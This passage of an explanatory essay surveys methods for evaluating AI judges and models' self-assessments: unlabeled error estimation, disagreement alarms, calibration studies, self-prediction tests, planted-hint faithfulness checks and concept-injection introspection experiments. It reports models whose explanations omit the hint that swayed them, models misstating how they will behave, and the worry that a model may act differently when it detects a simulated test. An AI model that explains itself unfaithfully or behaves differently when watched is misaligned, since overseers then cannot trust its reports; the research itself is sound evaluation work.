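Platanios and colleagues therefore dropped the assumption that errors are strictly independent. Three judges have seven unknown error rates (one for each judge, one for each pair erring together, and one for all three), but their agreement rates give only four equations. Many solutions fit, and the method chooses the one with the most nearly independent errors. With four classifiers, this reduced the average gap between estimated and true error rates on NELL to 0.5 percentage points. On a second task, matching brain scans to passages of a novel, the gap was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

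These are good results, but choosing the least dependent solution is still an assumption. It fails for identical copies because the least dependent explanation of their perfect agreement is that none of them made any errors. A follow-up, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), adds logical constraints between categories. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it a fruit, at least one is wrong, provided that someone has correctly specified that no city is a fruit.

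*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes a way to detect dependence between judges' errors. Each judge's accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so it can't be irrational. If the formula yields an irrational square root, the judges' errors were not exactly independent in that sample. This inference is valid, but judges with no common cause of error will also rarely be exactly independent in a sample, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. The check therefore can't distinguish chance dependence from a shared bias.

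Statisticians have extended these methods. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use a similar product rule for larger groups of classifiers. *AGORA* (2026) applies such ideas to model judges and points out that Dawid and Skene's approach does not fit when quality varies continuously, because it sorts items into distinct classes.

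For language models, the larger problem is shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and that Dawid and Skene's method beat a simple majority vote on only one of four tests.

### Without any assumption about shared errors

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what can be learned from models' labels alone about how common something is, such as toxic comments in a collection. They allow the models' errors to depend on each other in any way, since, they note, models share training text and developers train some models on the outputs of others.

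The labels alone cannot narrow down the proportion of comments that are toxic. The models might respond to toxic and harmless comments with exactly the same pattern of labels, in which case any proportion would produce the same data. Adding more comments or more models does not rule this out. Assuming that toxic comments get at least as many "toxic" labels as harmless ones doesn't rule it out either, because the numbers could still be equal.

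Testing the models on comments with known labels supplies the missing information. Suppose a model flags at least 90% of toxic comments and passes at least 95% of harmless ones in such a test, then flags 30% of a new collection. The toxic share of that collection can't exceed 33%, because the model would then have flagged more than 30% from the toxic comments alone. It can't be below 26% either, because even flagging every toxic comment and 5% of the harmless ones would give a total under 30%. These bounds hold whatever causes the errors, provided that the accuracy measured in the test carries over to the new collection.

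Chen and colleagues also show that counting votes discards information. Two "toxic" votes out of four are stronger evidence if they come from the two most reliable models. In an application with three models, using each model's measured accuracy made the range roughly half as wide as counting votes did.

### Alarms raised by disagreement

Agreement between judges is hard to interpret because it may come from shared error, but disagreement always means that at least one judge is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this fact to build an alarm for model judges. The user sets a standard, for example that every judge must be right more than half the time on each type of item. A program checks every possible make-up of the answer key. If none would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one judge falls short of it. The alarm doesn't assume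 that the judges are independent and, if the calculation is right, never gives a false alarm.

Corrada-Emmanuel tries it on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one or call a tie. One grader was GPT-4, and the other was the benchmark's creators, voting together. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the counts of their verdicts prove that at least one grader fails the 50% standard. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), a second paper, puts the threshold for the same items at about 46%.

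The counts don't support this, as a possible answer key shows:

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader's verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Other grader's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Most the one grader can have right | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Most the other grader can have right | 4 | 15 | 3 |

With this answer key, both graders could be right on at least two thirds of each type of item, so both could meet a 50% standard. The item-by-item record of their verdicts is also consistent with this.

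A weaker conclusion does follow from the counts. A grader can't correctly identify more ties than it calls. For both graders to be right on more than two thirds of each type, the key could contain at most 5 items of the first type, 14 of the second and 4 ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 items, so at least one grader is right no more than two thirds of the time on some type, and the alarm should go off only for standards above that. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the graders with a panel of human experts, both were below 50% on at least one type, so the original conclusion was true even though it did not follow from the counts.

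The method still works despite this mistake, and comparing verdicts item by item can make it more sensitive. Suppose two judges answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions and each says yes to 10, but they disagree on every question. Their totals match, yet exactly one of them is right on each question, so they can't both score above 50%.

Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the alarm can't identify the bad judge and doesn't go off when all the judges make the same mistake. It also assumes that each item has a right answer, which is doubtful for MT-Bench, where human graders agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. The user can enter a suspect answer key as another judge, as *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) also suggests, but the alarm won't show whether the key or the judges are wrong.

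### How many human labels a judge can save

Evaluators often combine a few human labels with many from a model judge. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People check another 500 and approve 75%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 500. The judge's approval rate is 7 points too high on those 500, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 73%. This correction assumes only that the 500 are a random sample and that the people are right. The estimate is still uncertain because 500 answers give only a rough measure of the judge's bias.

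Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much human labelling such a correction can save. The most it can do is multiply the value of each human label by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then proved that if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies.

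Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The formula gives a factor of 1.8, so 556 human labels with the judge are about as useful as 1,000 without it.

The judge may also save no human labels. If the model is right 95% of the time and the judge approves 95% of answers at random, the judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time and its approval rate equals the model's accuracy. But the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, so an evaluator who doesn't already know that the two rates match needs as many human labels as without the judge. A model that approves all its own answers saves no labels either, for the same reason.

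Without human labels, a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and wrong on the other 20. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 of the others, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, although B got 95 right.

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With plain right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. The models they tested are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

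The limit of 2 depends on the judge being no better at judging than the model is at answering. Some answers, such as a filled-in sudoku, are much easier to check than to produce. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 8. But an evaluator needs known answers to establish that advantage, because relying on the judge's own opinion of its verdicts would again mean judging a system's reliability from its own testimony.

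The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who treats them as the truth is measuring agreement with the annotator. If the annotator is right 90% of the time, a perfect judge will appear right 90% of the time. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the annotator's error rates and the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's. Independence is doubtful if the judge learned from the same annotators.

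## Experiments on models' ratings and predictions of themselves

Evaluators need known answers to correct a model judge, and known answers can also be used to test how accurately a model judges itself. Researchers ask a model how confident it is in an answer and then check whether the answer is correct, or they ask what it would do in some situation and then put it in that situation.

Testing a prediction this way does not require trusting the model's testimony. It can look like bootstrapping because the prediction is scored against the model's own output, but that output is what the prediction is about, and the experimenter observes it directly.

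### Ten answers and a confidence in each

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the proportion of answers that turn out correct. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and both get the same seven right:

| | Confidence in the seven right answers | Confidence in the three wrong answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 93.5% |

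Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it gave ten answers a confidence of 70% each and got seven of them right. But a user can't tell from those ratings which three answers to look up. Model B is badly overconfident, yet it gave every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one. Anyone who had seen it scored on a test could learn to recheck every answer below 95%. No such cutoff would help with model A, because its ratings are all the same.

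Researchers therefore use several measures. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort answers into bands by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The error is zero for model A and 23.5 percentage points for model B, if both of B's figures fall in the same band. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and model B scores 1.

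The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.21 and model B scores 0.245, so A ranks first, although B would be more useful to someone with time to check three answers.

### The first results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested a series of Anthropic's models with up to 52 billion parameters. They read off the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next tokens, rather than asking for a figure in words. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct.

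For open questions, such as trivia, arithmetic and short programs, the researchers had a model write an answer, asked it whether the answer was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". This probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than they improved this distinction, presumably because they showed how often such answers are true.

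Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. A model trained on trivia could partly predict which questions about arithmetic, code and story endings it would get right, but its probability estimates for those questions were poorly calibrated. To test whether such models had learned only how hard questions are in general, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, though it made only a small difference whether a model was trained on its own record of right and wrong answers or on the other's.

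### Confidence in words

Most of those tests used base models, whereas the public uses models that developers have post-trained. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two on MMLU, using six openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, but raised calibration error by 13 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added almost 3 more points to the calibration error.

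They then showed each model a question with one of the four options filled in as the answer, and asked how confident it was in that answer. In one condition the answer stood in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in the other it stood in the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own:

- by 16 points when the researchers read it from the probability of "true"
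- by 18 points when they asked for a percentage
- by 27 points when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

The researchers tested all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong in both conditions. Authorship therefore gave no information about whether an answer was correct, and the models' confidence should not have depended on it. On the verbal scale, the bias was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

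A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned on the same questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the calibration error was 8.5 points measured from the probabilities and 62.5 points measured from its stated confidence.

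On four easier tests the gap was usually small, and the models' confidence was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A user who had checked it only on easy questions would not have known how far off it was on hard ones. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence figure less than 5% of the time on three of the five tests, so there was usually nothing to check.

Results for leading systems are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier models. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence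 differed reliably between models, so high confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

Confidence was more informative in a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit, and the model then attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning that between a problem it settled and one it did not, it had usually, but far from always, given the higher probability to the one it settled. This result was harder to achieve because the model had already left out everything it rated below 50%, which removed the easiest distinctions.

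Some users try to correct a model's overconfidence by telling it to doubt itself. Such prompts often also tell the model to check its work, so any improvement may come from the checking. *DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2027) separated the effects of the two instructions using 6,400 computer-generated puzzles and six small models. Adding a sentence of self-doubt to a prompt that already asked for checking changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.6 points, with three models improving and three getting worse. These changes may partly reflect the length of the answers. On the plain form of the puzzles, the added sentence raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that reached the length limit before finishing from about 5% to 10%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong.

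### Nine questions about one's own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, ask a broader question, which is whether a model can predict what it will do. They call this ability self-modelling and test it with nine tasks, on problems about mathematics, programming, safety and social bias:

| What the model has to state | What the researchers compare it with |
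|---|---|
| Whether an edit to the prompt will change its answer | Its usual answers with and without the edit |
| The probability that an edit will change its answer | How often the answer changes |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | How often each edit changes it |
| Which part of the prompt most affects its answer | How often removing each part changes it |
| An edit that would change its answer | Whether the edit does so |
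| The full output it will give | The output it gives |
| How often some feature, such as a loop in a program, will appear | How often it appears |
| The probability that it will answer correctly | Its score against a human answer key |
| The confidence it reported earlier | The earlier figure |

Raw scores on such tasks can mislead. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore calculate a model's skill by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, a simple rule based on the model's overall behavior that ignores the particular example. A skill of zero means the model did no better than this rule. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1.

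In one problem that leading models got wrong, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so their combined weight is 623 pounds. The researchers added a remark that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds, although the arithmetic gives 498. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 622 in all ten trials, GPT-5.5 in nine, and Claude Opus 4.7 in three. When asked separately whether the remark would change their answer, all three replied that it would not, because they would rely on the arithmetic. That was true of Opus in most trials and false of the other two. As with Reid's honest man and liar, the models gave the same reply whether it was true or false.

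Opus also made a mistake about one prompt, which included an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation produced. Opus ignored the instruction in all five trials but named it as the part of the prompt that most affected its answer, which someone might also have guessed from reading the prompt.

### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues then trained three open models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when a prediction matched their behaviour and, by a smaller amount, when a reply followed the required format. Average skill rose in all three. Some of this rise may have come from better formatting, because the tests counted any unreadable reply as a complete failure. The researchers estimated how much of the rise in raw scores came from better predictions.

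The overall average also hides a difference between tasks. For two of the nine, predicting the full output and proposing an edit, the researchers set the dummy predictor's score at zero, so any success at all counts as skill. Averaging their published results for the other seven tasks gives a less encouraging picture:

| Model | Skill on all nine tasks, before and after | Skill on the other seven, before and after | Share of the rise in raw scores from better predictions |
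|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007, 0.092 | −0.104, 0.000 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.108, 0.120 | −0.013, −0.002 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.080, 0.127 | −0.027, −0.001 | 38% |

On those seven tasks, training raised the models only to the level of the dummy predictor. The models improved on some tasks. For example, Llama's skill at picking the most disruptive of three edits rose from −0.058 to 0.112. But results on other tasks offset these gains, and GPT-OSS became worse at predicting whether an edit would change its answer.

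The researchers also tested whether self-reports help an auditor. In each of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to provoke bad behaviour from a target model in up to ten turns of conversation. In one condition, it first read the target's answers to three questions about the target's own weak points. These reports sometimes helped it provoke slightly worse behaviour, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error, and Zeng and colleagues do not claim a benefit. For Llama and GPT-OSS, self-modelling training made the auditor rely more on the reports even when their accuracy fell, as judged by another model. An auditor may trust a clearer and more specific report more without having better grounds to.

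### Whether a model predicts itself better than others can

A model could predict itself well without any special knowledge of its own workings, just as a colleague can often predict what someone will say in a meeting. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such knowledge by training one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples, then comparing how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. The models had to predict simple properties of short answers, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning first.

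Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new information about how it would behave. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This result is harder to explain by memory of the earlier training.

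This advantage did not appear on every task. Llama predicted whether a hint or an "Are you sure?" would sway its answer with 74.5% accuracy, slightly below the 76.5% GPT-4o achieved when predicting Llama. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out a short answer internally and then identify the property, which it could not do for a whole review.

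That would help to explain why Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage, since many of their questions are about how an edit would change an answer. Qwen3 8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama predicted itself. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted itself better than the other did. In predicting Qwen's behaviour, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS 0.067. In predicting GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS had a skill of 0.125 and Qwen 0.085.

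Other recent results are also divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the cross-training test with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about how changes to a prompt would affect them, and each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict more of it. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations of its answers helped others predict it more than outside models' explanations did.

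Researchers also disagree about what an advantage would mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection to Binder and colleagues' conclusion: a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. Training both models on the same examples does not remove this difference. The behaviour-change experiment only partly answers the objection, because the retrained model still resembles itself more than it resembles its former self.

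Someone who only wants to know how a model will behave does not need to settle this dispute. If an outsider with the same record predicts the model equally well, the model's testimony adds no evidence beyond that record. If the model does have an advantage, it has so far been found mainly on tasks where, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, one could simply run the model and observe what it does.

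### When the assessment and the conclusion disagree

If scored tests show that a model's self-assessments are usually right, a developer might make the model drop any conclusion it judges unjustified. The philosopher Eno Agolli, in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, calls this rule the veto and argues that it can make a model worse. An agent is epistemically akratic if it keeps believing something while judging the belief unjustified, and Agolli thinks an AI agent in this state may be doing the right thing.

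In the example, an agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable outside evaluator has warned that the reasoning behind each is probably defective. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in 100. Whether the agent keeps a conclusion depends on an internal signal, which its self-assessment cannot consult. The self-assessment relies on something else, such as a quick check of the disputed step:

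| | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the conclusion, assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps the conclusion, assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops the conclusion, assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Agent drops the conclusion, assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

The assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the assessment rejects, and the assessment is wrong in 57 of those. If the agent earns a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses one for each defective one, it scores 50 without the veto and 37 with it.

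The arithmetic is correct, but 920 right verdicts is only 20 more than an assessment would get by rejecting everything. The agent's own decisions to keep or drop conclusions are right 950 times. When two yes-or-no verdicts differ, exactly one of them is right, so the agent's decisions, which are more accurate overall, must be right in most of the cases where they disagree with the assessment.

The result also depends on how many defective conclusions the signal leads the agent to keep. Of the 880 that the assessment rejects, the agent keeps 44, or 5%. If it kept 10%, or 88, the veto would raise its score from 6 to 37. The two policies are equally good at about 6.5%. With the original counts, the veto is still the better policy if the harm of keeping a defective conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of keeping a sound one, as it surely is for an agent that recommends surgery.

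The example therefore shows only that such a case is possible, which is all Agolli claims. In support of parts of the example, Kumaran and colleagues found that the probability a Google model, Gemma 3 12B, assigned to its answer predicted whether it would abandon that answer after contrary advice. But no study has yet shown an agent whose internal signal tracks sound reasoning after a credible warning while its self-assessment has no access to that signal.

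Agolli proposes treating a rejection as a reason to check a conclusion rather than drop it. This works well in the example. Among the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved ones. Suppose that each check deducts 0.2 points and reveals any defect. Reporting all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked then scores 13 points, while checking them first scores 36.8.

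A tester can apply the argument without settling whether machines have beliefs. Before letting a self-assessment override a model's output, the tester should score the self-assessment separately on the cases where it would do so.

### Questions that nobody can score

All of these experiments avoid circularity because researchers independently check what the model says about itself. But people most want a model's self-assessment when they can't check it independently.

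Suppose a bank asks a model 1,000 questions about its borrowers, and the model assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The bank can check 600 of the answers and finds 540 correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated on those. Nobody can check the other 400. They could all be right or all be wrong, so the results show only that the model's overall accuracy is between 54% and 94%. To conclude that it is 90%, the bank has to assume that the questions it can't check are like those it can. If it asks the model whether they are alike and accepts the answer, it is again relying on the model's testimony.

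The assumption is often doubtful. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia were poorly calibrated on arithmetic and code, and those that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested were far more overconfident on a hard exam than on easier tests. Questions may be impossible to check because they are harder or because the facts are obscure, and either could also make the model less accurate. Developers can't easily fix this through training, because training a model to state the right confidence also requires answers that someone can score.

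Some questions that seem impossible to score can be scored. Nobody knew the answers to the open problems that Khaitan and colleagues used, but mathematicians can check a proof once it exists. Other answers can be checked, but doing so is expensive. If the bank paid investigators to settle a random 40 of its 400 remaining questions, and the model had answered 36 of them correctly, its accuracy on all 400 would probably be between about 77% and 96%.

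When even that is impossible, a tester can still score the model on several sets of questions, each more like the ones that matter, and see whether its calibration holds up. If calibration gets steadily worse, the tester has good reason not to trust the model's stated confidence on the questions that matter. If calibration stays the same, the tester has some support for trusting that confidence, though calibration might still worsen just beyond the last set anyone could score.

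Predictions of behaviour have the same limit. A researcher can run a model on almost any prompt, but can't safely test what it would do with control of a real power grid. The researcher can simulate the grid, but the model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

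## Experiments on models' explanations and reports of their inner states

A researcher can check a model's prediction of what it will do by running the model. An explanation is harder to check because it is about why the model acted as it did, which a record of its actions doesn't show. For example, when the lender's model gave an applicant's debts as the reason for a rejection, no one could tell from the rejection alone whether the postcode had made the difference.

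Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that produced the answer. Researchers measure it by changing one factor at a time. The lender could resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. If the model now approves it, the postcode affected the decision, and an explanation that mentioned only debts left out a cause. The lender could also keep the postcode and reduce the debts. If the model still rejects the application, the rejection did not depend on the higher debts, however sensible the explanation sounded.

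### A planted hint

Researchers often plant a factor that plainly should not matter. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, with Sydney as option A and Canberra as option B, and the tester adds "Hint: A" at the end. Answers vary from run to run, so the tester asks the question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it:

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
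| Model answers Sydney | 5 | 60 |
| Model answers Canberra | 95 | 40 |

The tester then asks the model to explain each of the 60 wrong answers. The model mentions the hint in 12 explanations and cites Sydney's size or harbour in the other 48. About 5 of the 60 answers would probably have been wrong without the hint, so the hint produced about 55 of them. At least 43 explanations therefore leave out the hint that produced the answer. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect the omission.

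In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-8B. They added hints to questions from the MMLU exam, choosing the questions so that the hint changed the model's answer in roughly half of them. They then asked the model whether its answer would change if they removed the hint. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, so it missed at least four fifths of the changes.

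A test like this can detect the omission only of factors that somebody thought to plant. A model's explanations may always mention the hints it followed but still leave out postcodes. Results also vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were substantially more faithful than models that don't. But the comparison used only one exam and one kind of hint, and other researchers found that written reasoning was often unfaithful in natural settings too.

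Researchers can also alter a model's written reasoning, by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting a mistake, and see whether the final answer changes. If a mistake in the third step makes no difference, the model may not have relied on that step. But it may instead have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the model didn't rely on its written reasoning. Such checks matter more as models improve, because several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

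### Injecting a thought

A model could cite a hint as an influence on its answer by rereading the prompt and guessing that hints tend to sway answers. To find out whether a report depends on an inner state, researchers have to change the state while keeping the prompt the same.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model could detect a concept inserted into its activations. These are long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when he asked it about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject one, but he didn't mention bread.

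To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before it used the word for the concept, and it had to name the right concept. If it had used the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text, as any reader could. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the strongest models in the experiment and now several generations old, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

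Injections might simply make a model say yes to everything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it said yes no more often than without the injections. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only so that it could talk about bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept even if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

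With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%, so a correct report from Opus 4.1 is good evidence of an injection. A trial without a successful report is poor evidence that nothing was injected, since it lowers a prior probability of 50% only to about 44%. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

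Even a successful report may be only partly true. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment could not confirm that description, and the prompt may have suggested it. The experiment tested only whether the model detected the injected thought and named it correctly, though a reader who sees it do both might well believe the rest of the reply too.

Another experiment shows that a report can depend on an inner state and still be false. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense. The model said the word was an accident when asked about it in the next turn. When Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model said the word was intentional. This answer apparently depended on the model's earlier activations, but it was false because Lindsey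 had inserted both the word and the pattern.

### Noticing a thought and naming it

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection experiment with openly available models, whose inner workings outsiders can examine and alter. The main one was Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers compared its base model, its post-trained version, and a post-trained version from which they had removed the pattern of activity that drives refusals. The last two columns start from an even chance that somebody injected a concept:

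| Version | Says yes when there is an injection | Says yes when there is none | Chance of an injection after a "yes" | Chance after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| Post-trained | 11% | 0% | close to 100% | 47% |
| Post-trained, refusals removed | 64% | 7% | 90% | 28% |

The base model claims to detect injected thoughts more often than the ordinary post-trained model does, but it makes these claims just as often when there is no injected thought, so they don't indicate whether one is present. A demonstration that showed only its correct detections would make it seem able to tell the difference.

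The researchers removed the refusal pattern because they suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this habit suppresses true reports. The result supports this suspicion. Removing the pattern made a "no" moderately good evidence about the model's inner state, whereas it is almost uninformative in the ordinary post-trained model. The removal also caused some false alarms, and stronger injections made the altered model less coherent.

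The researchers then traced how the post-trained model arrives at a "yes". Some of its components push it towards "No" by default, and an injected pattern activates many others that suppress them. With a stronger injection, the model detected the thought in 39.5% of trials. This fell to 10.1% when the researchers reset the "No" components to their usual level. Even after the reset, the model could often name the concept if the researchers started its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. It did so in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before the reset.

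Noticing a thought and naming it therefore rely on largely different parts of the model, so a model can get one right and the other wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a replication by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected that something was unusual but often made up the concept. Anyone testing self-reports needs to score detection and naming separately.

The worry that an injection merely encourages "yes" is stronger for some models than for others. When Godet tested Mistral-22B, injections encouraged a "yes" about as much when the model was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. In Gemma, the researchers found that no single direction of activity accounted for detection. For example, they could sometimes trigger a "yes"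 both by adding a pattern and by subtracting it, which a simple push towards "yes" would not explain.

The wording of the question also matters. Gemma and a larger Qwen model detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt didn't describe the experiment and only asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Opus 4.1 answered yes to a similar question in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it recognised the injected concept. People who ask a chatbot about its inner states usually ask in this vaguer way.

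These experiments show that some reports by some models depend on the state they describe and don't just repeat training text. They don't show that a model can accurately explain why it rejected a loan application, just as a person who reliably notices a pinprick may be wrong about why they chose their job. An injected state is also artificial, and researchers can score the model's report of it only because someone outside the model chose what to inject.

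### The history of a denial

Šekrst proposes that a self-report counts as evidence of an inner state only if the "I" in the report refers to the system producing it and the state plays a part in producing the report. Similarly, a person who says it is raining gives evidence about the weather if the rain is among the reasons they said it, but a recording of the same sentence gives no evidence about today's weather, even if it is raining.

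Šekrst's phrase counts show that the stock denial of consciousness enters the training text abruptly. The words "as an AI language model" never occurred in the 383 billion tokens of pretraining text for the Pythia models. They occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in text like that used to pretrain the OLMo 2 models, but about 2,664 times per billion in the sample dialogues that turned OLMo 2 into an assistant. Before training on those dialogues, OLMo 2 gave "feelings" a 0.1% probability of being the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Afterwards, the probability was 25%.

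The finished assistant, with about one billion parameters, gave different accounts of itself depending on how Šekrst asked:

| Request | Most common reply | Number out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Are you conscious? | Denial | 23 |
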